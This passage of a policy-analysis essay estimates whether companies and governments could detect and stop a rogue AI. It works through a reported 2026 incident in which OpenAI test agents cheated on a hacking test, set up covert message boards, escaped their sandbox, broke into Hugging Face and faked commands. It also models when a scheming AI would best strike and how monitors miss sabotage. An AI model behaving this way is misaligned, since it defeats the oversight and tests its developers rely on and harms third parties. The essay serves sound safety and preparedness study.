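A strategic AI poses a different problem because it can choose when the race begins. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses Bostrom's *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. Such an AI could do much of its preparation as part of its ordinary work. Suppose it needs 100 days to prepare but can do 90 days of that through tasks its operators have approved. It then needs only 10 more days when it commits its first unwanted act, so R is 0.35 instead of 0.87.

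But waiting is risky for the AI. ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* describes a model of when to use a cyber weapon. The weapon's owner gains by waiting until the stakes are high enough, but may lose the weapon if someone finds and patches the weakness it exploits. An AI that waits may similarly lose its chance if its developer replaces or retrains it. In the example, the AI has a 13% chance of success if it acts now and 65% if it waits until it needs only 10 days. Waiting is better unless the chance of replacement or discovery in the meantime is above about 80%.

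*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies a related choice. In each period people may shut the AI down, and the AI can accept a one-off loss to overpower them and remove that risk. A greater risk of shutdown gives it more reason to confront them. In the analysis, however, confrontation always works, which amounts to setting R to zero. If confrontation could fail, it would be less attractive to the AI.

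The race formula doesn't include any of these choices. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* states that the probability of winning a race is not a strategic equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other does. Calculating R for an average starting time may be good enough when an AI causes harm through a badly worded task. If the AI plans ahead, the estimator should work out the AI's best time to start and calculate R for that time.

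### Conditions other than speed

A response can also fail for reasons that have little to do with speed. Sienicki and Sienicki write people's capacity to intervene as a function of six factors, but they don't specify its form or calibrate it. Observability, localisation, authority, isolation and fallback make intervention easier, while dependence on the AI makes it harder.

| Factor | Where it enters the timing model | What the model leaves out |
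|---|---|---|
| Observability: people can see what the AI is doing | Detection time | Activity that leaves no visible trace |
| Localisation: they can find the process responsible | Attribution time | Parts of it that nobody finds |
| Authority: someone has effective power to intervene | Decision time | Cases in which nobody has that power |
| Isolation: they can cut off the relevant parts | Containment time | Cases in which cutting them off doesn't work |
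| Fallback: essential services can run without the AI | Nowhere | The whole factor |
| Dependence: important services rely on the AI | Nowhere directly | The cost of switching it off, and the resulting pressure to leave it on |

The clearest omission is fallback, the ability to keep services running without the AI. Two hospitals might detect a hostile AI equally quickly and have the same switch to disconnect it. If only one can treat patients without the AI, the other can't use the switch without endangering them and may hesitate for days. An estimator could count the hesitation as a longer decision time, but the estimate would still leave out the harm to patients. More backups don't always help. Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy can keep services going during a shutdown, but extra instances of the dangerous process make it harder to stop. The fallback therefore has to be independent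 of whatever has failed.

The model only partly covers authority and isolation. It includes how long they take, but assumes that somebody can eventually decide and that containment works once in place. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also treats time as only one requirement of meaningful control, along with authority inside the organisation and independent oversight from outside. It argues that outsiders can ask, warn or publish about most AI laboratories today, but cannot stop anything.

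The simplest correction is to multiply the result of the race by the probability that these conditions hold. If somebody has the power to act in 90% of cases, and isolation works in 80% of those, R against the 100-day AI falls from 0.87 to 0.87 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.63. Faster detection could raise this to 0.72 at most, because in the other 28% of cases nobody can act or the isolation fails.

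## Measure response times in real incidents

The examples above used invented delays. Real ones have to come from incidents in which people had to stop an AI. The most useful so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published timelines, outside researchers studied part of the evidence, and there was more than one response to measure. OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong four times in eight weeks, and Hugging Face fought off the same agents without knowing whose they were.

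OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. It gives an AI agent (a model that can operate a computer by itself) a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal server, Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks often looked for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for material about the test.

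### From the first message to the last checkpoint

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's report. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on Artifactory | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
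| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11 July | Took secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran code there at 16:07 | |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action against Hugging Face at 14:14 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
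| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 23 July | | OpenAI had reports that every workload using the model family was shut down |
| 29 July | | OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that it had since found |

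By 27 June, the on-call staff had traced the alert to ExploitGym and seen that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have acted on this information, still didn't know about the message board or its significance.

The clean-up of 5 July was quick but incomplete. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. At 00:06 on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the July activity while the earlier message board and internet route were open. It thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of a message board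 more obvious to later agents. Eradication may therefore also have to cover what a model has learned, because the model could still look for a new place to leave messages after OpenAI had deleted the old ones.

### Which stage was slowest

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First unintended internet access (26 May) to the alert of 27 June | 32 days |
| The same start to the security incident of 5 July | 40 days |
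| The same start to the alert of 19 July | 54 days |
| Renewed internet access (8 July) to the alert of 19 July | 11.5 days |
| First code run on Hugging Face to the alert of 19 July | 7.8 days |
| Alert of 19 July to the first steps to stop the tests | 5.6 hours |
| Alert of 19 July to attribution of the Hugging Face attack | 12 to 36 hours |
| Attribution to the reported shutdown of the model family | About 3 days |
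| Attribution to the shutdown of the last checkpoint | About 9 days |
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face to the agents' last action there | 58 hours |
| That last action to Hugging Face's announcement | About 3 days |

For OpenAI, the split between detection time and decision time depends on who counts as able to respond. If the team that saw forbidden internet access in late May counts, detection took very little time and the decision to stop the tests for good took nearly eight weeks. If only the security responders count, detection took 32 days and the decision took another 22 days.

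On either reading, OpenAI lost far more time before it decided to act than afterwards. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises the warning signs that OpenAI missed despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. The sensor worked on 27 June, but the people who read it drew the wrong conclusion. Measuring detection by how quickly a sensor raises an alarm would therefore give far too short a time for this incident.

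However, counting from 26 May treats several runs of different models as one incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that training of a new "highly persistent" model did not start until 11 June. This model appears to have done most of the damage in July. OpenAI also has no evidence connecting some of the May activity on Hugging Face's site to the later break-in. Counting from 8 July is fairer to OpenAI's security staff, but counting from 26 May is better for judging whether the company as a whole would notice that its agents had begun to misbehave.

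Hugging Face was faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July at the earliest, the agents had been taking secrets for at least 43 hours when the company noticed, and it then needed at most 14 hours to cut them off. Detection was again the slowest stage before containment. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security systems had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody had connected them. It was also a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

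Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the model flagged the intrusion. AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days. But the commercial models the company tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A team that hasn't prepared such a model may get less help from AI than it expected.

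### A week without attribution

Hugging Face contained the attack and removed the agents from its systems without knowing which model had attacked it or who was running the model. This is evidence that responders can contain an attack without identifying the attacker, at least when they only need to protect their own machines. The agents still controlled machines at OpenAI and went on to break into more of them.

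OpenAI's account suggests that luck played a large part in making the connection, because each company held part of the evidence and they put it together while discussing other matters. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating the alert of 19 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

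IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives a different timeline, citing Reuters sources who said that OpenAI identified its agent on 16 July but didn't contact Hugging Face about it until 20 July. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, OpenAI told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't say what they were. If the sources are right, OpenAI took three days after containment to identify its agent and four more to tell Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, it took seven days to identify the agent and then told Hugging Face at once. Hugging Face waited a week in either case, but the sources' version would suggest that OpenAI was less willing to share what it knew.

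A week of uncertainty could itself be dangerous. Schneier (2026) points out in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Governments might then have had to decide how to respond before anyone knew whether a person had ordered the attack.

Early accounts of an incident are also poor data. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, a day after attribution, but Willison could reconstruct the May and June events only after the Black Hat talk of 5 August. His timeline doesn't include the alert of 27 June, which became public 60 days later, on 26 August, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. An estimator who used only the July statements would have missed the clearest failure in the response.

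Even the detailed timelines disagree by hours. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an outside customer's machine to use as a base. According to noze's account of Hugging Face's evidence, they had full control of that machine by 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI first confirms this at 11:34.

### What the times imply for R

The race formula uses an average time for each stage. The incident provides only one observation, which the table below treats as if it were the average. For OpenAI, attribution takes one day, and decision and containment together take three days, from 20 to 23 July.

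| Whose response | Detection | R if the AI needs 100 days | R if the AI needs 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, counting from 26 May | 54 days | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI, counting from 8 July | 11.5 days | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face, without attribution | 1.8 days | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The choice of starting date changes the figure against the faster AI threefold, while the end date matters less. If containment lasted until OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint on 29 July, the 0.33 falls to 0.22. Hugging Face's higher figures are for an easier task, since it only had to drive the agents out of its own systems.

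These numbers are much less certain than they look. If detection happens at a constant rate, a single observation of 11.5 days gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 450 days for the average detection time. The incident rules out very fast detection at OpenAI in July 2026, but it is weak evidence of how slow detection usually is.

### Whether an earlier alarm would have been enough

On 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert to begin stopping the tests. At that speed, it could have begun stopping the agents before they ran code at Hugging Face if an alert had come before 10:33 on 11 July. To begin before the agents took their first secrets, it would have needed an alert before 23:04 on 10 July. The actual alert came more than a week after both times.

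OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of what agents write as they reason. It claims that the new system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left enough time to respond. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

But OpenAI made this judgement about an attack it already understood. Its report gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because staff who receive many false alarms may take the next one less seriously. Staff also have to act on an alert. OpenAI's security staff received three between 27 June and 19 July. They let the test continue after the first, on 27 June, and the company resumed testing within two days of the second, on 5 July. Only the third led to a lasting stop. If the new monitoring had a 90% chance of catching such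 an attack in time and staff had a 50% chance of stopping it once alerted, the overall chance of preventing it would be 45%. To improve the staff's chance of stopping an attack, OpenAI expects them to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

The speed of the final response is less reassuring given what the agents did before it. At 14:43 on 19 July, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own cybersecurity monitoring tool. By 16:00 they had full control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. The agents don't appear to have used the credentials to interfere with the monitoring. An AI trying to stay hidden would have had good reason to do that, and the response might then have come too late.

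### What METR and Redwood established

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried out the only outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. Almost all of it dates from 7 to 13 July.

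They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents acted as coordinators. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents whose working time was nearly over for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances on the test. The threshold model of Crawley and Tanaka assumes that AI agents can gain from cooperation, and in this case they did. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have. They couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped, though, because some of it ended in conflict or duplicated work.

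Hugging Face also misjudged the agents' aim, thinking that they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. Responders who misjudge an AI's aim may guess its next target wrongly and protect the answers while the AI looks for something else.

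People should get less credit for ending the attack because many of the agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face's records show the same decline, with noze reporting 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The attack had lost about half its daily volume before Hugging Face cut off access. An AI that controlled its own computers would not have had its runs end at a time that helped the defenders, so an R estimated from this containment is probably too high for such an AI.

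The investigators also checked whether the agents had falsified the evidence. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents always said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators couldn't rule out more thorough fakes, which would have been harder to find.

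OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal. Their scope excluded the May activity, the break-ins at OpenAI after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The stage-by-stage times for OpenAI therefore rely mainly on the company's own account.

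There was too much evidence for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that their agents had lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Responders to a larger incident might also have to rely on a model related to the one that attacked.

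### How alarming the incident was

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much darker conclusion in a personal capacity. To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Those earlier cases mostly involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file, whereas this incident involved more than a thousand agents working for days on a shared plan. Cotra expects that frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and gradually gain control of how the company develops AI. Cotra fears that this incident could be the last clear warning, because a later group might hide better.

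Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says in Scientific American that the agent did what it was asked and found a way to cheat, and he disagrees that anything ran amok. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. It also says the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software its customers use.

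Woodward's correction to headlines about rebellion is fair, but somebody still had to stop the agents, which recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI's figure is mostly about U, the probability that an AI becomes unfriendly, and is less reassuring about internal tests, where companies deliberately remove such protections to measure what a model can do. The underlying behaviour doesn't seem rare. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AISI caught all five frontier models it tested trying to cheat in cyber evaluations, in 8% to 14% of cases. Fortune (2026) adds that experts had long expected such behaviour and still don't know how to prevent it.

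Cotra's comparison measures how far AI behaviour has moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. A takeover would also require the agents to survive a search by people who knew about them, and these agents did not. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it ended six processes that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that they had used for messages, all within the first hours of 20 July. The disagreement is therefore about whether a similar group would try to hide from people, and whether it could hide long enough for such a search to fail. The incident shows that agents can organise and tamper with records, but it is weak evidence on whether they can hide from people, because these agents hardly tried.

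### What incident records leave out

Recorded detection times are too short on average because they leave out incidents that nobody has detected yet. The effect can be large. Suppose that detection takes 60 days on average, at a constant rate, and that a researcher examines a group of incidents 30 days after they all began. People will have detected only 39% of them, with an average detection time of about 14 days, less than a quarter of the true figure.

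The problem is worst for new kinds of AI, because the incidents that take longest to detect haven't been found yet. OpenAI's reconstruction begins with a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, 91 days before the company connected its agents to the attack. AISI considers its counts of cheating models a lower bound.

Published records are biased in the other direction too. When staff notice a misbehaving agent and stop it within ten minutes, they have little reason to write a public report, so most well-known incidents are ones where the response was slow enough for something to go wrong. The two biases don't simply cancel, because missing quick successes make people look worse at handling an AI that is easy to see, while missing undetected cases make them look better at handling one that hides. A developer could reduce both biases by recording every alert, including those its staff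 dismissed, and later searching old transcripts for incidents that raised no alert.

The main limitation of this incident is that the agents were conspicuous, which better record-keeping would not change. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. All three of its alerts came from activity that a careful AI might have avoided. The agents scanned the network in June, sent so much traffic to Artifactory in July that it failed, and used Artifactory's access rights to make unusual requests two weeks later. Without those mistakes, the first warning might have been Hugging Face's announcement, which named neither the model nor its operator. The measured times are therefore reasonable starting points for a Level 2 AI that ignores the people watching it, but 11.5 days is better treated as a minimum for an AI that hides from them.

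## Judge whether companies and governments could and would act

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were moving through the company's network, and still advised that the test could go on. The timing examples allowed for failures like this by assuming an invented 90% chance that somebody has the power to act. For a real institution, an estimator has to judge both whether people there could stop an AI and whether they would. If a company would be able to stop an AI in 90% of cases, and would do so in time in 60% of those, the chance that it acts in time is 54%.

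### Five questions to ask of an institution

| Question | Evidence to look for | Where the answer enters the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears of a suspicious AI first, and whom must they tell? | A call list that works at weekends | Detection time |
| Who may order a stop, and who may lift it? | A written rule that names a deputy | Decision time |
| How long does a stop take? | Logs of real stops | Containment time |
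| What obliges the owner of the computers to comply? | A law or contract in force, not a bill | The chance that anybody can act |
| Has anyone rehearsed it? | A dated drill with timings | How far to trust the other answers |

Drills have to include times when the response would be slow. Suppose only one manager may order a stop. In 80% of cases she does so after an hour, and in the rest the alert waits 36 hours until Monday morning. The average delay is eight hours, but a drill held on a Tuesday would show a delay of only one hour.

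Researchers were asking such questions well before the Hugging Face attack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to urgent threats from AI. Loss of control was one of its three scenarios. The paper borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also have to prepare for threats whose timing and form they don't know.

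A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that nobody had set a clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, each person who sees a warning has to decide alone whether it is serious enough to alert others. The report recommended that AI developers write escalation rules and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who raise the alarm.

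### Company stop rules and kill switches

OpenAI now has such a rule. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says responders must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

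If staff follow the rule, a pause comes within about an hour of detection. On 19 July, that would have been before the agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets. In the race formula, the rule cuts the time for attribution, decision and containment from the four days OpenAI needed to about an hour. If the AI needs 10 days and detection still takes 11.5, R rises from 0.33 to 0.46. If monitoring also cuts detection to one day, R is 0.91.

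However, the rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the staff misjudged how much the alert mattered, and people who do that can dismiss an alert in five minutes. The definition of a severe alert therefore matters as much as the deadline. OpenAI says it is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

In July, nobody was using OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and whenever its Astra models use tools. But as Fortune points out, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company designs its training to limit this risk.

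Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports figures Anthropic has published on how often its monitoring misses sabotage. In the test, the monitor checked each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. It missed 20 of them every time and caught eight every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so overall it caught between 23% and 47% of attempts. People had designed these attacks to be hard to spot, and everyday misbehaviour may be easier to catch. An AI that could work out which attacks the monitor misses would evade it more often, because it could use only those.

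If OpenAI's monitoring caught half of all dangerous cases within a day and the rest still took 11.5 days to detect, R against the 10-day AI would be about 0.68. That is twice the figure for July, but it leaves almost a one in three chance of failure.

OpenAI's eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This would save time and remove the chance that a tired engineer dismisses a real alarm. But false alarms limit how much a company can let software stop. Suppose a company makes 100,000 agent runs a day, one run in a million is dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and one real alarm every ten days at best. The company could tolerate stopping 100 single runs a day by mistake, but not stopping all its training 100 times a day. So it makes sense for software to stop individual agents and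 for people to decide on anything larger. OpenAI plans different responses for different levels of severity.

Commercial kill switches work on a similar principle. An operator of MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a Salesforce product, can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the software blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The company claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the software manages, but the agents in July used stolen ones. Axios also notes that a strong AI may run across many computers, so shutting down one of them would not stop it.

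### What governments can order today

The clearest recent use of state power over an AI model came in June 2026 and was unrelated to runaway AI. Three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government issued a directive that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links to national security and a dispute over a possible security flaw. The directive used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains that Anthropic disabled access for everyone because it could not separate American users from others. The White House gave the company less than 90 minutes, according to a press report quoted in OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*.

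So the US government can get a leading model taken off the market very quickly, at least when the company cooperates. But export controls govern who may use a model, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was internal and had no customers. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 also lets presidents close or take over wire communication networks in a war or under the threat of one. Congress wrote it long before data centres existed, and it is unclear whether it would cover an attack that no state had ordered.

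The AI Kill Switch Act would create a power meant for the purpose. Under the bill, which Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on the day of its introduction, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out what it would leave uncovered:

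- It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and not to incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, would fall outside it on both counts.
- The operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If regulators treat each new model as a new system, the newest and most capable ones may not qualify.
- Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident. If a report took that long on average and only the government could stop the AI, R against the 10-day AI could not exceed 0.40, however quickly officials acted afterwards.

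A state report that Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommends cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The ceiling on R would rise to 0.83 if delays averaged 48 hours and to 0.91 if they averaged 24. Under the recommendations, which are not law, the state could order a shutdown if the company failed to act, and the order would stay in force during any appeal. Independent experts would regularly test whether models could resist being shut down. Models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, according to the report.

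The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). That may be slightly too strong, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency. But Parliament didn't write the act for a threat that develops within hours. The UK Government (2026) has invited views on a coming review of the act. The government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a minister's answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

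Some MPs proposed a more specific power, which would have let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a significant risk, according to Computer Weekly. TechRound adds that operators would have had to hold emergency exercises and install the equipment to carry out such an order, which would have answered the questions about speed and rehearsal. The government rejected a similar amendment in the House of Lords. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. The argument is sound for an AI running abroad, but a British switch would still be useful against one running in a British data centre.

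The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep assessing and reducing risks, protect the models and report serious incidents promptly. In the same TechRadar article, an executive at a software company notes that these duties include no "red button". Article 93 of the act does let the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, but this process is slower. It was designed for product safety, and a recall does little about an agent that has already escaped onto other people's machines.

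China has gone furthest in officially recognizing the danger. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in particular regions during major security incidents, with State Council approval. Such broad powers should speed up decisions once officials agree that there is an emergency, but they don't help if a local official or a company is reluctant to report bad news.

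In all four places, the company that runs the AI would have to do most of the work of stopping it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown under the American proposals, what would be shut off and when. An estimator should therefore expect little help from governments in a fast incident inside one company, and more in a slow one that spreads across many.

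### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has tested how officials might use their powers in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, starting in the spring of 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

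In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they don't communicate.

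The players' first problem was attribution, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter further Chinese action, for example against Taiwan. If an AI had attacked, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China might therefore mobilise against the country whose help it needed most. In the race formula, waiting a week for attribution limits R against a 10-day AI to 0.59, even if every other stage is instant.

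The players therefore looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face similarly drove out its attackers without knowing whose they were. A country that had prepared these measures could begin before it knew who was responsible, and would lose less from a slow investigation.

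But the players didn't know which systems they could shut down. They doubted that the government could coordinate a wide shutdown, and they had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also couldn't say what a shutdown would do to the economy. In the second turn they wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Two groups discussed whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, but neither reached agreement.

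Many players thought that an effective response in the second turn might be nearly impossible. This shouldn't be read as an estimate of R, because the designers had decided in advance that the AI would spread worldwide before anyone identified it, which a good response might have prevented. The exercise also gave the players no plan to carry out, and Smith and colleagues intend to run it again with better tools and prepared responses. The exercise is good evidence that experienced people found no usable plan in 2025, but it can't show how well they would have done with one.

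Other governments have also begun to rehearse. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials at a time play cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The crisis began with criminals exploiting a fictional AI model that the government had backed. Officials practised deciding whether to switch off a model their own government had promoted, though criminal misuse is a different problem from an AI acting for itself.

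### Reasons not to stop

The people with the power to stop an AI also have reasons to wait, the simplest of which is cost. Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 million, and a dangerous AI would do $1 billion of damage if it kept running. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 5%. But if the company expects to pay for only $100 million of the damage, because the rest falls on strangers, it will want to be more than 50% sure. If the shutdown would also lose it $60 million of business to a rival, the total cost of $110 million would exceed the company's share of the damage, and even certainty that the AI is dangerous wouldn't justify stopping it on commercial grounds alone.

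The figures are invented, but each pressure is real. Companies increasingly rely on a few AI models for their daily work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security company Illumio warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt that work overnight. Smaller firms are more likely to depend on a single model. Shutting AI down therefore becomes more disruptive as more people use it, unless they keep other ways of working.

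The executive writing in TechRadar objects that a general off switch would halt thousands of harmless systems to stop one agent. He wants companies to know exactly what each agent can reach, so that they can cut off that agent alone. He is right that people would hesitate less to use such a targeted shutdown, because it would disrupt little else. But companies would still need a general switch when nobody yet knows which agents are involved.

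Rivalry affects governments too. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that the US and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Each may worry that a shutdown at home would give the other the lead. Britain could switch off its own data centres while its companies kept using models that run abroad. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*, the head of the British cloud provider Civo supports emergency powers but says they don't change Britain's reliance on foreign technology.

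Doubt about the evidence gives everyone else a reason to wait. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, an AI that actively escapes control will become a significant risk. An official who wrongly shuts down a popular service will have to explain it in public, but if she waits and is wrong, she can point to the experts who saw no danger. The 30-minute rule is valuable mainly because nobody at OpenAI should have to justify a pause that the rule required.

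### The pauses of 2026

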